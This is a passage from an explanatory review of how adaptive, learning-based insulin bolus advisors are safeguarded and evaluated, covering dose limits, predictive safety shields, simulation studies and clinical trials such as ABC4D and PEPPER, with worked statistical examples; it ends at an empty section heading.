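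The loss from missing readings probably occurred because the researchers replaced them with the target value, 144 mg/dL. They did this so that the PID controller wouldn't give a large dose without data, but the learned controller couldn't distinguish the inserted value from a real reading. In a bolus advisor, the same substitution could cause a severe low. If glucose is 80 mg/dL and the software uses 144, the dose is 64 ÷ 45 = 1.4 U too large, and a person who should have ended at 110 mg/dL would end at 46.

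TD3-BC also did worse when its training records came from a PID controller with the 20th-best settings instead of the best ones. Its time in range was 13.2 percentage points lower, and its time below 70 mg/dL was 8.1 points higher. It still did better than the poorly tuned controller it had learned from.

The study also shows why evaluators should test the version that patients would use. Emerson and colleagues compared their method with an online one, which learns by trying doses on the virtual patient. In 13.3% of the online method's test runs, glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. Earlier studies of similar software had reported better results, but they saved copies during training and tested the best one. Emerson and colleagues tested the final copy, because when software keeps learning in daily use, no one can pick the best version in advance.

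### Limits on the dose and on learning

The simplest safeguard is a maximum dose. Cai and colleagues cap each bolus at 20 U, which would prevent the largest overdoses from typing errors. If a person enters 600 g of carbohydrate instead of 60, the formula gives 60 U and the cap reduces it to 20. That is still 14 U too much and could kill them. The smallest of the virtual children described earlier needs 17.6 U a day, so the cap would allow more than a day's insulin in one dose.

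A cap therefore has to fit the person. One option is to cap the dose at a percentage of the standard formula's dose. A limit of 125% would allow at most 7.5 U for the 60 g meal. But the formula uses the same carbohydrate figure, so entering 600 g by mistake would raise the limit to 75 U. An advisor needs both a percentage limit, which restricts the effect of errors in the learned part, and a fixed personal maximum, which restricts the effect of errors in the inputs.

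Evaluators should test these limits in the running software rather than rely on the written description. Cai and colleagues' equation puts a lower and an upper bound on the change from the last dose, and their table sets both to 3 U. Taken literally, this would require every dose to differ from the previous one by exactly 3 U. This is presumably a notation error, but the same error in code would be dangerous.

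Insulin-on-board limits protect against stacking. The fixed rules that Kwon and colleagues tested allow a correction only when insulin on board is below 2 U. Two units lower glucose by 90 mg/dL in the person from the examples, but by 300 mg/dL in a small child with a correction factor of 150. A limit based on the expected fall in glucose would be better than one based on units. Kwon and colleagues' simulator also rejects a second bolus within 60 minutes, which prevents some double doses but also blocks insulin for a second helping. Neither rule works if a dose is missing from the record, so an advisor for people who inject should prompt the user about unrecorded insulin before it recommends a correction.

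Limits on changes to settings slow the effect of bad data, but small changes can add up, as the earlier example of seven daily cuts showed. A second limit can prevent this by keeping each setting within a range around the value a clinician last approved. If the approved ratio is 10 and the software can move it only between 8 and 12, the dose for a 60 g meal cannot exceed 7.5 U, however many updates there are. A clinician would have to approve any move outside the range. The software should also not learn from any meal with missing readings, a suspected unrecorded dose or an illness.

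*Safe Linear Leveling Bandits* (2021) applies a similar idea to software that learns doses directly. For each patient and meal, the software starts from the dose a tuned standard calculator would give, which it assumes is safe. The researchers tuned the calculator until more than 99% of its recommendations were safe. Few real patients have settings that good, and if the calculator's ratio is wrong, the search starts from an unsafe dose.

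### Refusing to give a dose

An advisor can withhold a recommendation when it lacks the data to calculate a dose safely, for example if the last glucose reading is too old. *AIDCare* also locks its calculator when glucose is low. Withholding a recommendation avoids the hidden error caused by substituting a normal value for missing data, but it may leave the patient without insulin for a meal.

Refusals could be frequent. In 400 tests of *AIDCare*'s software with made-up patient profiles, processing did not finish in 4.5%. If the same rate applied to three meals a day, the user would get no result about once a week. The evaluator should therefore check what happens next. A reasonable fallback is the standard formula, using the last approved settings and a glucose value the person measures and enters. The screen should show that the advisor has switched to it. Otherwise, the person may guess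 a dose, and the advisor may later learn from that guess with no record of where it came from.

### PEPPER's four safety modules

PEPPER, the European advisor that adjusts carbohydrate ratios from similar past meals, combines several safeguards. *Safety and Feasibility of the PEPPER Adaptive Bolus Advisor and Safety System* lists four modules:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Predictive alerts and alarms | Warn the person about a glucose problem before it happens |
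| Predictive low-glucose suspend | Stops a pump's insulin when a low is likely |
| Carbohydrate recommendation | Suggests an amount to eat, adjusted to the person |
| Dynamic bolus constraint | Limits the bolus, with a limit that changes with the situation |

Only the bolus constraint acts before the person takes the insulin. The other modules reduce the harm afterwards, at different speeds. If a dose was 2 U too large, fast-acting carbohydrate can cover the excess within minutes, but a pump that delivers 1 U of basal insulin an hour would have to stop for two hours to withhold the same amount. People who inject can't use the suspend function, so they depend more on the alarm and on having food nearby.

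The modules may also fail together. A sensor that reads too high could delay the alarm, leave the pump running and set the bolus limit too high. An evaluator should test each module alone and then all of them with the same faulty sensor. Good safeguards also don't guarantee better glucose control overall. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports a randomised trial in which the full system did not significantly improve time in range over a standard calculator.

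### Checking each dose against a forecast

Kwon and colleagues built a more elaborate safeguard, which they call a predictive shield. It checks the dosing software's choices every five minutes:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield strongly favours 15 g of carbohydrate and penalises every bolus.
2. If glucose is from 60 to 80 mg/dL, the shield makes no forecasts, because small errors near the limit caused it to recommend food too often.
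3. If glucose is 80 mg/dL or above, the shield takes the boluses the dosing software rates most highly and pairs each one with every available meal size. It forecasts glucose for each pair and penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high.

A separate rule penalises larger boluses whenever glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The forecaster combines several learned patterns of glucose change and adjusts the mix to each patient's recent data, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining.

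The researchers prove a bound on the risk of a low. Suppose that, with probability of at least 1 − α, the forecast is never more than ε too high at any point in the forecast period. If the shield accepts only doses whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then:

Probability that glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL ≥ 1 − α

For example, with ε = 10, the shield accepts a dose if the lowest forecast glucose is 82 mg/dL. True glucose then stays at 72 mg/dL or above if the forecast is at most 10 mg/dL too high, but falls to 52 mg/dL if the forecast is 30 mg/dL too high.

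The proof is sound, but its assumption may not hold for new patients. Kwon and colleagues chose the 10 mg/dL margin because it was about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. On unseen type 1 patients, the average error was 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. Only forecasts that are too high matter for this bound, but with the average error for children, a margin of 10 would be reliable only if the forecasts were nearly always too low.

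An evaluator can measure α by changing doses in a simulator and counting how often the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high. Changing the doses is essential because a forecaster that has wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose can look accurate on ordinary days. If α is 10%, the bound allows up to about 110 lows a year for a person who takes three boluses a day. A wider margin would lower that figure, but the shield would also reject more of the doses people need.

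The bound has two further gaps. First, it covers only the forecast period, and the researchers tested their forecaster up to two hours ahead, while a bolus acts for longer. Second, the shield only makes the doses it rejects less likely to be selected, using a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 on a logarithmic scale. With a penalty of 5, a dose the software originally chose 95% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of selection if the only alternative was safe. A real product should block such a dose completely.

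### What the shield achieved

The paper's headline result is a gain of 13 to 14 points in time in range for two of the stronger algorithms, PPO-Lag and CPO. Those gains are for simulated type 2 diabetes treated with a pump:

| Algorithm | Gain in type 2 diabetes | Gain in type 1 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 14.15 points | 8.05 points |
| CPO | 13.54 points | 4.70 points |

Across all eight algorithms, the average gain in type 1 diabetes was about 4.5 points. The paper's text gives 6.08, which is close to the average for the six that improved. The other two, CUP and PCPO, got slightly worse.

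Kwon and colleagues also compared the shield with three fixed rules. Below 70 mg/dL, the rules give carbohydrate and block insulin. Above 250 mg/dL, they force a correction if insulin on board is under 2 U. If glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling, they block every bolus. The table averages the paper's detailed type 1 results over the eight algorithms:

| Measure | No shield | Fixed rules | Predictive shield |
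|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 73.3% | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| Risk index | 7.6 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Low-glucose events | 11.4% | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| High-glucose events | 6.8% | 15.4% | 6.2% |

The event rates are not shares of time, since they don't add up to 100% with time in range.

The fixed rules worsened the risk index for all eight algorithms, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that they often do more harm than having no shield. But the rules also produced the fewest lows for every algorithm, far fewer than the predictive shield did. Because the BGRI gives lows and highs similar weight, it can worsen despite a large cut in lows if highs increase enough. For someone who has severe lows without warning, the fixed rules might be the better choice.

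The rule that blocks every bolus when glucose is below 100 mg/dL probably explains part of the rise in highs. If the person in the examples starts a 60 g meal at 95 mg/dL with glucose falling slightly, they still need about 5.7 U for the food. Under the rule they get no insulin for it, and their glucose could rise to 365 mg/dL. A better rule would reduce or delay the meal dose and block only corrections.

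The fixed rules beat the predictive shield on time in range and the risk index in only one case, with PCPO in simulated type 2 diabetes without a pump. Time in range was 47.3% with the rules and 45.4% with the shield. The predictive shield mostly chooses among doses that the original software favours, so it can't help much when those are all poor, whereas fixed rules can override the software entirely.

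The shield's results also depend on the patient eating when told to. The dosing software recommends meals as well as boluses, and in the main tests the virtual patients followed every recommendation that passed the simulator's safety checks. A bolus advisor can suggest carbohydrate, but the person may be asleep or have none nearby. When virtual patients accepted only half of the recommendations, time in range with the shield fell from 83.4% to 80.8% for CPO and from 86.2% to 76.5% for another algorithm, CRPO. These figures pool all types of diabetes. They are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best time in range.

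Evaluators should also record how often each safeguard intervenes, by logging the dose before and after it. For the seven algorithms that worked, the predictive shield intervened in 28% to 34% of decisions. At that rate it determines much of the dosing, and its faults matter as much as those of the software it checks. If a limit often cuts an advisor's recommendation from 12 U to 7 U, the final doses may look safe, but the person depends on that limit working every time.

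## Trials in people

In a trial, people inject the doses an advisor recommends, so researchers can observe results they could only estimate from simulations and old records. These doses also expose participants to the advisor's errors, so researchers start with a few people under close supervision and lengthen the trial only if nothing goes wrong. Supervision limits what a trial can show, because staff may prevent the episodes of low blood sugar that researchers need to count.

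### From a supervised day to months at home

ABC4D, the Imperial College London advisor that revises its settings from past meals, went through three stages of testing. Reddy and colleagues first tested it with four people in a clinic for 8.5 hours. The participants ate a breakfast with 40 g of carbohydrate and a lunch with 50 g, used the app for their doses, and gave a blood sample every half hour. Nobody's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL and the software had no faults, so the team moved to a six-week home study with ten people. The third stage was a randomised trial.

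A supervised day is a sensible first step because staff can treat a low within minutes. But four people eating two meals each provide only eight meals of data. Even with no lows in those meals, the true rate could still be as high as 31% of meals (upper 95% confidence limit). ABC4D also revises its settings weekly, so a one-day trial can test its dose calculations but not how it learns.

A short trial can include a deliberate challenge, such as exercise. Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes charity, describes a pilot at the University of Virginia in which 15 adults did aerobic exercise in the early afternoon. A calculator that tracks insulin sensitivity then reduced their dinner dose, which made lows after dinner less likely without causing more highs.

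Other projects divide the stages differently. Avari's *Clinical evaluation of a novel adaptive bolus calculator and safety system* describes testing PEPPER, the European advisor, by starting with the safety system alone, then adding the bolus advisor, and finally testing the whole system in a randomised trial. Adding one part at a time makes it easier to trace a new problem to its source. Researchers in Virginia have combined two stages in one trial, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* describes as about 36 hours in a hotel followed by a week at home with remote monitoring.

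The home stage has to last long enough for the settings to change. In *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison* (2022), software adjusted the settings of people using automated insulin delivery. After 13 weeks, it had raised their carbohydrate ratios by a median of 45%. For the person in the earlier examples, that would raise the ratio from 10 to 14.5 g per unit and lower the dose for a 60 g meal from 6 U to 4.1 U. A two-week trial could have tested quite different doses from those reached at 13 weeks. Even after 13 weeks, time in range had not improved significantly.

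### Choices that affect the result

Researchers planning a trial must first decide whom to exclude. Reddy and colleagues left out people with recurrent severe lows. *Safety and Feasibility of the PEPPER Adaptive Bolus Advisor and Safety System* included only people who could feel a low coming, and excluded anyone who had had a severe low or ketoacidosis in the previous six months. These exclusions protect participants, but earlier lows strongly predict later ones, so such a trial will probably record fewer severe lows than would occur with the same advisor in everyday use.

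Before randomisation, participants often go through a run-in, a period when everyone uses the same equipment. During PEPPER's four-week run-in, participants wore a CGM and used a standard calculator, and the team adjusted their settings where necessary. People who start wearing a CGM may improve just because they can see their glucose. *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives the median time in range as 55.0% during the run-in, 58.4% later on the standard calculator and 62.5% on PEPPER. Comparing PEPPER only with the run-in would suggest a gain of 7.5 percentage points, but time in range also rose by 3.4 points on the standard calculator.

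The comparator matters even when the software group clearly improves. Wu and colleagues list a trial of dosing software in 80 people who injected insulin:

| Group | Time in range, start → end | p value for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing software | 53.3% → 57.7% | 0.003 |
| Control | 54.9% → 58.2% | 0.20 |

The software group's gain was just 1.1 points larger than the control group's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.86). Only the software group's change was statistically significant, so a report on that group alone would make the software look effective.

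PEPPER and the ABC4D randomised trial used a crossover design, in which each person uses both treatments in random order. This largely cancels out differences between people, so the trial needs fewer participants. A crossover is harder with an advisor that learns, because someone who remembers the learned settings could keep using them in the control period. PEPPER's participants never saw those settings and went back to their original ones afterwards. The break between treatments, called a washout, lasted three to four weeks in PEPPER and six weeks in ABC4D. The main drawback of a crossover is that a person who leaves halfway provides data on only one treatment.

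Clinicians may also check the advisor's changes, so the trial tests the software and the clinicians together. The ABC4D pilot worked this way, and so did PEPPER, whose clinicians reviewed proposed revisions twice a week. For the typical participant, 46% of meals passed review and entered the software's memory. Clinicians or automatic rules rejected the rest, for example because the person had eaten again within five hours, had more than 4 U of insulin on board or had eaten less than 20 g of carbohydrate.

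The PEPPER researchers say that software could apply these criteria without a clinician, and would have to if many people used the system. They are probably right that software could apply them, but a clinician may also stop a change that meets every criterion and still looks wrong. An evaluator should ask how often clinicians did this and calculate the doses that the stopped changes would have produced. If clinicians did it often, the trial's safety record can't show that the system would be safe without them.

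Researchers also need a stopping rule, which states in advance what will pause or end the trial. ABC4D's clinic day worked like one, since the home study began only after the day passed without a low or a software fault. In a longer trial, a simple count of severe lows is a weak rule. For example, researchers might plan to pause a 12-week trial of 50 people after four severe lows, which normally occur at 0.1 per person-year. They would pause a harmless advisor about 3% of the time by chance, but would pause one that tripled the rate only about 45% of the time. A better approach is to investigate each severe low when it happens and set a second limit on something more common, such as readings below 54 mg/dL within five hours of a recommended dose.

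The primary outcome determines how many people a trial needs. PEPPER and the ABC4D randomised trial both used time in range, which barely reflects lows. In the ABC4D trial, this outcome covered only 7 am to 10 pm, although insulin for a late dinner can still be acting after 10 pm. The ABC4D pilot's primary outcome, the number of lows after meals, was better suited to a safety question.

### ABC4D

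The ten adults in the ABC4D pilot injected their insulin and had an average age of 47 and an average HbA1c of 8.4%. They wore a CGM but could not see its readings, and they visited the clinic each week. Reddy and colleagues compared the six hours after meals in the first and last weeks:

| Outcome per person | Week 1 | Week 6 | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lows after meals, median | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
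| Times needing carbohydrate for a low, mean | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Correction boluses after meals, mean | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Nobody had a severe low. All the changes were in the desired direction, but none was statistically significant, and without a control group they could reflect the weekly attention participants received. The sensors also recorded an average of 5.6 days per person in week 6, compared with 6.5 in week 1. If the counts were not adjusted for this, the shorter recording could explain a fall of about 14%.

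Lows rose in week 5, mainly because one participant took extra corrections after meals, the stacking problem described earlier. The researchers left out one person's week 6 data because of a flu-like illness. This makes the comparison cleaner, but illness is one of the conditions in which an advisor's learned settings are most likely to be wrong.

*Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes* (2023) reports the randomised trial. After a two-week run-in, 37 adults who injected insulin used ABC4D and a non-adaptive calculator for 12 weeks each. The researchers analysed data from 33 of them. Their median HbA1c at the start was 7.7%, which left less room for improvement than in the pilot.

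| Median change from the start | ABC4D | Standard calculator | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime time in range | +0.1 points | +1.9 points | 0.53 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | −0.1 points | −0.1 points | 0.85 |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.0 points | −0.1 points | 0.84 |

The last two rows come from Wu and colleagues, who also list four adverse events. The investigators linked none of these to the advisor. There were no severe lows. HbA1c rose by about 0.2 percentage points with ABC4D and fell by about 0.2 with the standard calculator, but only 17 people had complete results and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Satisfaction with treatment improved less with ABC4D (p = 0.03).

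According to MedPath's *Clinical Assessment of a Novel Advanced Bolus Calculator for Type 1 Diabetes*, the trial aimed to show that ABC4D was non-inferior to a standard calculator, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. This requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall on the acceptable side of that margin. A p value of 0.53 can't establish non-inferiority, because it shows only that the trial found no clear difference. The published conclusion that the two calculators gave the same level of control is therefore stronger than the p value supports.

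Participants often changed the doses ABC4D recommended. The typical participant accepted 78.7% of its meal recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the standard calculator's, and made larger reductions when changing ABC4D's doses. No severe lows occurred with the doses people chose to take, but some of these were lower than ABC4D had recommended. If participants had good reason to reduce them, the advisor could cause more lows among users who trusted it more.

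### PEPPER

The PEPPER trial enrolled 58 adults in London and Girona, some on injections and some on pumps. Of the 58, 54 finished the run-in, 50 were randomised, 45 completed the first 12 weeks and 34 completed both treatments. Ten of the losses occurred because Cellnovo, which made the trial's pump, left the market and the supply ran out. Other people dropped out early because they had to carry too many devices or because the pump ejected its cartridge or lost its wireless signal.

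The control group used a standard calculator and ordinary CGM alarms. PEPPER added both the learning advisor and the safety system, so the trial can't separate their effects.

| Outcome | PEPPER | Standard calculator | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range, median | 62.5% | 58.4% | 0.27 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, median | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.64 |
| Time below 54 mg/dL, median | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.84 |
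| Severe lows | 0 | 1 | |
| Ketoacidosis | 0 | 1 | |

The severe low happened at night. The ketoacidosis was mild and followed a urinary infection and the use of spoiled insulin. Both people recovered. The trial also recorded a case of appendicitis and a fall that broke a bone in the foot. The investigators judged both unrelated to PEPPER. Low glucose can cause falls, so an evaluator should check the CGM trace from just before any fall, whichever treatment the person was using.

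The difference of 4.1 points in time in range amounts to about an hour a day, which would be worth having if it were real. But the researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10.7 points, so it could easily have missed one of 4. The main analysis also lost much of the advantage of a crossover by comparing the two treatments as if different people had used them. A paired analysis of the 33 people who completed both treatments and used the advisor found a median gain of 4.2 points with PEPPER and 1.2 with the control (p = 0.10). This weakly suggests a benefit, but the analysis excluded everyone who left the trial.

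The choice to measure glucose over only the last 28 days of each 12-week period matters more for safety. It leaves out the first eight weeks, when PEPPER had the fewest past meals to learn from. A rise in mild lows during those weeks would not appear in the table, though a severe low should still appear among the adverse events.

The typical participant accepted 87% of PEPPER's recommendations. When participants chose another dose, it usually differed by about 1.5 U, enough to change glucose by 68 mg/dL in the person from the examples. The safety system cut or raised about 5% of the typical participant's doses to keep them within limits based on the ratio and correction factor. Participants felt they had lows more often on PEPPER (p = 0.03), although the sensors showed no increase. The researchers plausibly suggest that the extra warnings of predicted lows gave this impression. People who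 believe an advisor causes lows may stop following it.

### A learned meal dose in type 2 diabetes

In *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested meal doses chosen by a learning algorithm in adults with type 2 diabetes. Most people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin and respond to it weakly, so an extra unit of insulin usually lowers their glucose less than it would in type 1 diabetes. The results therefore can't establish that the algorithm is safe for people with type 1.

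Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 119 people with an HbA1c of at least 8.0% at a Beijing hospital to one of two groups. For 59 of them, an algorithm used CGM data to set each dose before a meal, under a physician's supervision. Physicians chose the doses for the other 60. Median time in range was 72.4% with the algorithm and 71.2% with physicians alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −6.00 to +10.94 percentage points, entirely above the preset non-inferiority margin of −7.5. The trial therefore showed that the algorithm was non-inferior to physicians alone, which ABC4D's p value could not show for that system.

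The safety result is harder to interpret. The margin for time below 54 mg/dL was 2.0 percentage points, or 29 minutes a day, which is twice the total that the consensus targets allow. The median was 0.0% in both groups, well within the margin. But at least three quarters of the people in each group spent essentially no time below 54 mg/dL, so the median doesn't reflect the few who did. A count of those people in each group, with their lowest readings, would be more useful.

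*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) describes another non-inferiority trial in type 2 diabetes, which compared AI-assisted dosing of hospital patients with dosing by senior physicians. A hospital is even less like the setting of a person dosing alone at home.

### Trials without results yet

The University of Virginia is behind several newer trials, whose names are easy to confuse. The main difference for an evaluator is whether the software advises or delivers insulin:

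| Trial | What the software does | Participants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsuLearn, for people who inject | Advises | 7 of 12 planned | Completed October 2025 |
| Bolus priming (NCT06728059) | Delivers automatically | 16 planned | Listed as enrolling |
| Follow-on bolus priming (NCT07517770) | Delivers automatically | 50 planned | Due to finish April 2027 |
| InsuLearn-SMA, ages 14 to 21 | Sets meal doses for people using automated delivery | 2 of 6 planned | Completed April 2026 |

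None has published results.

InsuLearn is the closest to the advisors discussed here. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *InsuLearn Feasibility With Type 1 Diabetes Patients Under MDI Therapy* describes a trial in which participants log their doses and meals with a connected insulin pen for four weeks. The software then suggests a dose for each type of meal, such as a high-carbohydrate dinner, and a physician can change it. Each person spends two days in a hotel, one on these doses and one on their usual method, eating three standard meals a day. Syfrah (2024), on a site that copies registry entries, gives the primary outcome as LBGI over the six hours after each meal. LBGI suits a safety question much better than time in range does.

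However, the trial is very small. Seven people ate three meals each on InsuLearn, for a total of 21, and even if none led to a low, the true rate could be about 13%. There is also no washout between the two days. If breakfast on the second morning is at 8 am and lunch is at noon, the last two of the six hours after breakfast follow a lunch dose from the other method, so a low in those two hours could come from either method.

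The bolus-priming software is a reinforcement-learning addition to AIDANET, an automated insulin delivery system. UVA (2025) announced the trial after the FDA approved testing of the software, which does not permit its sale. Syfrah describes the system as running on a phone that connects wirelessly to the pump. Because delivery is automated, nobody approves each dose. In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, participants use AIDANET at home for a week, test it with and without the addition in a hotel, then use the full version at home for another week. According to BiotechHunter, another registry copy, participants use each version for 18 hours in the hotel, and the trial was due to finish in July 2025.

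These participants have more protection than most users would. They must live with, or within about 30 minutes of, a companion who knows how to deal with a severe low. The trial excludes anyone who had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year.

The follow-on trial, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, is a larger step, with two weeks planned on a hybrid system, two on AIDANET without AI bolus priming and four on AIDANET with it. UVA Health tells volunteers to expect about nine weeks, with mostly remote visits. Good results would support automated delivery with a pump that can correct itself, but would be much weaker evidence about a single injected dose.

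InsuLearn-SMA falls between the two types. UVA Health describes it to volunteers as a button that learns their habits and replaces carbohydrate counting. The person still announces the meal, but automated delivery can compensate for part of a poor dose. *Safety and Feasibility of a Self-Learning Bolus Calculator With Simplified Meal Announcement* records that the trial closed with two participants, although Syfrah had listed a target of six. A trial of two people can show whether the equipment works but is too small to show how often it causes lows.

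### What the two reviews found

*Adaptive bolus calculators for people with type 1 diabetes*, by Unsworth, Avari and colleagues, covers trials up to October 2022 and includes six. All were either small feasibility studies or too small to detect the effect being tested. Overall, they showed no significant improvement in glucose. Two found less time with low glucose after meals or a smaller change in glucose, but both were short and took place in controlled conditions.

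The reviewers rated all six trials at high risk of bias because participants and researchers knew which calculator was in use. Participants who know that software is adjusting their dose may eat more or check their glucose more often, and researchers who know the treatment may judge adverse events differently. Blinding would be possible for some advisors. ABC4D hides its settings and shows the user a dose, so both calculators could run in the same app without a label showing which is in use. PEPPER would be harder to disguise because it has extra alarms.

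Wu and colleagues' review covers 11 randomised trials published up to January 2026. It defines AI broadly, so it includes trials of software that estimates or detects meals, helps adjust insulin settings, or controls a pump. Only two of the trials, PEPPER and ABC4D, tested adaptive bolus calculators. Six of the 11 trials raised some concerns about bias, and the other five were at high risk.

The clearest short-term gains came from help with meals. In one trial, the photo app SNAQ raised time in range by 6.6 percentage points among people using automated pumps. Bolus calculators and other dosing advice mostly had mixed results or no effect.

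The review's abstract states that the trials reported no serious safety events, but its results list five, all in the comparison groups. Two were the severe low and the ketoacidosis in PEPPER. The other three, two severe lows and one case of ketoacidosis, occurred in ADVICE4U, a 24-week trial in pump users aged 10 to 21. In that trial, physicians adjusted the comparison group's pump settings, while software guided the adjustments in the other group. The split favors the software, but if both groups were equally at risk, all three events would still occur in the physicians' group one time in eight. Time below 54 mg/dL was slightly higher with the software, at 1.3% compared with 1.0%.

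The gaps in the safety data are a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues mark safety as "not reported" for seven of the 11 trials in their table, but their text counts six. We can't assume that a trial had no severe lows because it didn't report any. Even when a small trial does report time spent with low glucose, it may settle little, as the AIDANET pilot shows. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes time below 70 mg/dL as low, at 1.6%, among the six adults who used the system for a week. Wu and colleagues give 0.9% for the same people under usual care. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.1, or about 44 more minutes a day.

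Neither review is fully independent of the trials. Avari, Oliver and Reddy worked on both PEPPER and the first review, and several of the second review's authors are at Imperial College London, where ABC4D originated. Still, the reviews' conclusions are hardly promotional. Wu and colleagues call the evidence "bounded reassurance", which is fair for the trials that reported safety.

### How many severe lows could a trial miss?

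The reassurance has a numerical limit. If severe lows occur at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is:

Chance of no severe lows = e^(−rate × person-years)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that happens when rate × person-years = 3:

Upper limit = 3 ÷ person-years

The rule of three, used earlier for meals, also applies to time. Fifty people over 12 weeks provide 50 × 12 ÷ 52 = 11.5 person-years. If none of them has a severe low, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 11.5 = 0.26 per person-year. At that rate, the average user would have a severe low about every four years, and 1,000 users would have 260 a year.

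The published trials are smaller:

| Trial | Person-years on the advisor | Severe lows | Upper limit per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC4D pilot, 10 people | 1.2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| ABC4D randomised trial, 33 people | 7.6 | 0 | 0.39 |
| PEPPER, 39 people | 9.0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| All three together | 17.8 | 0 | 0.17 |

The PEPPER row counts only people who completed 12 weeks on the advisor. The last row is a rough guide because it combines results from different software.

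For comparison, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* recorded 1.82 severe lows per 100 person-years with automated delivery, or 0.018 per person-year. The limit of 0.26 is about 14 times that rate. A trial with no severe lows would need about 165 person-years, or about 700 people followed for 12 weeks, to rule out a rate above 0.018.

Showing that an advisor is no worse than a standard calculator takes even more people. PEPPER's control group had one severe low in about 9.2 person-years and the PEPPER group had none in 9.0, but one event is too few to tell which is safer. If the standard calculator's true rate of severe lows were 0.1 per person-year and an advisor doubled it, researchers would need about 235 person-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 1,000 people per group for 12 weeks.

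The rule of three also assumes that everyone has the same risk. If an advisor learns dangerous settings for one person in 50, a trial of 50 people has a 36% chance of including none of the people affected. Glucose falls below 54 mg/dL much more often than severe lows occur, so even a small trial can detect a general increase in lows by measuring time below that level.

The investigators in all three trials saw no severe lows on the advisor in a small, selected group. The trial reports call their advisors "safe", which is a broader claim than this evidence supports. In the PEPPER trial, 39 adults who could feel their lows used the advisor for 12 weeks, with clinicians reviewing its revisions, and had no severe lows. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.33 severe lows per person-year.

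## Why simulated gains may not appear in daily life

Developers simulated both ABC4D and PEPPER before the randomised trials, so comparing the simulation and trial results can show how well simulated gains carry over to people. For ABC4D, Herrero, Pesl and colleagues compared fixed settings with adaptive ones over three months in ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents. They published the simulation in 2015, and Pesl also reports it in *A Personalised and Adaptive Insulin Dosing Decision Support System* (2016). Torrent-Fontbona and López simulated PEPPER's advisor for 90 days in 11 virtual adults, 11 adolescents and 11 children, and compared it with the simulator's default treatment.

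### Simulated and human results side by side

Both trials enrolled only adults, so the table leaves out the younger virtual patients. Each cell shows the comparator's result first and the advisor's second.

| Test | Time in range | Difference | Time below 70 mg/dL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC4D, 10 virtual adults | 87.2% → 90.1% | +2.9 points | 2.7% → 0.4% | −2.3 points |
| ABC4D, trial in 33 adults | Change of +1.9 → +0.1 points | −1.8 points | Change of −0.1 → −0.1 points | 0.0 points |
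| PEPPER, 11 virtual adults | 74.4% → 84.0% | +9.6 points | 13.8% → 3.0% | −10.8 points |
| PEPPER, trial with about 40 adults per treatment | 58.4% → 62.5% | +4.1 points | 2.3% → 2.2% | −0.1 points |

The simulated figures are averages and the trial figures are medians, so the differences are only roughly comparable. For ABC4D, the table gives changes from the start of the trial, and time in range covers only the daytime.

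In simulation, adults using ABC4D spent 2.9 percentage points more time in range, but this gain could easily be chance (p = 0.5), so a trial that found no gain doesn't contradict it. The simulation did show a significant fall in hypoglycemia (p = 0.03), but the trial did not.

The gap between the simulated and trial gains is wider for PEPPER, but it is uncertain. A range calculated from the trial's p value of 0.27 suggests the true gain could be between about −3 and +11 points, which includes the simulated gain of 9.6 points.

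The simulated and trial versions of the advisors also differed. The simulated ABC4D kept separate settings for breakfast, lunch and dinner. In the trial version, users also entered how fast the meal would be absorbed and whether they would exercise, according to the trial's registration, listed in the research database Epistemonikos. With three absorption speeds and three exercise levels, that makes 27 kinds of meal instead of three. Over twelve weeks of three meals a day, the simulated version would have 84 meals of each kind to learn from, and the trial version an average of about nine. PEPPER's advisor matched meals on four inputs in simulation and nine in the trial, which also added the safety system.

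Results can differ even more between two simulations of the same method than between a simulation and a trial. Torrent-Fontbona and López reran the 2015 ABC4D method to compare it with their own. Pesl reports that ABC4D raised time in range in virtual adolescents from 61.7% to 73.3%, a gain of 11.6 percentage points. In the rerun, time in range was 49.3% with ABC4D and 55.2% with the default treatment, a loss of 5.9 points. The rerun added changes in insulin sensitivity from exercise and assumed different errors in carbohydrate estimates. Researchers may also tune a competing method less carefully than their own.

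### Lows that the trial participants didn't have

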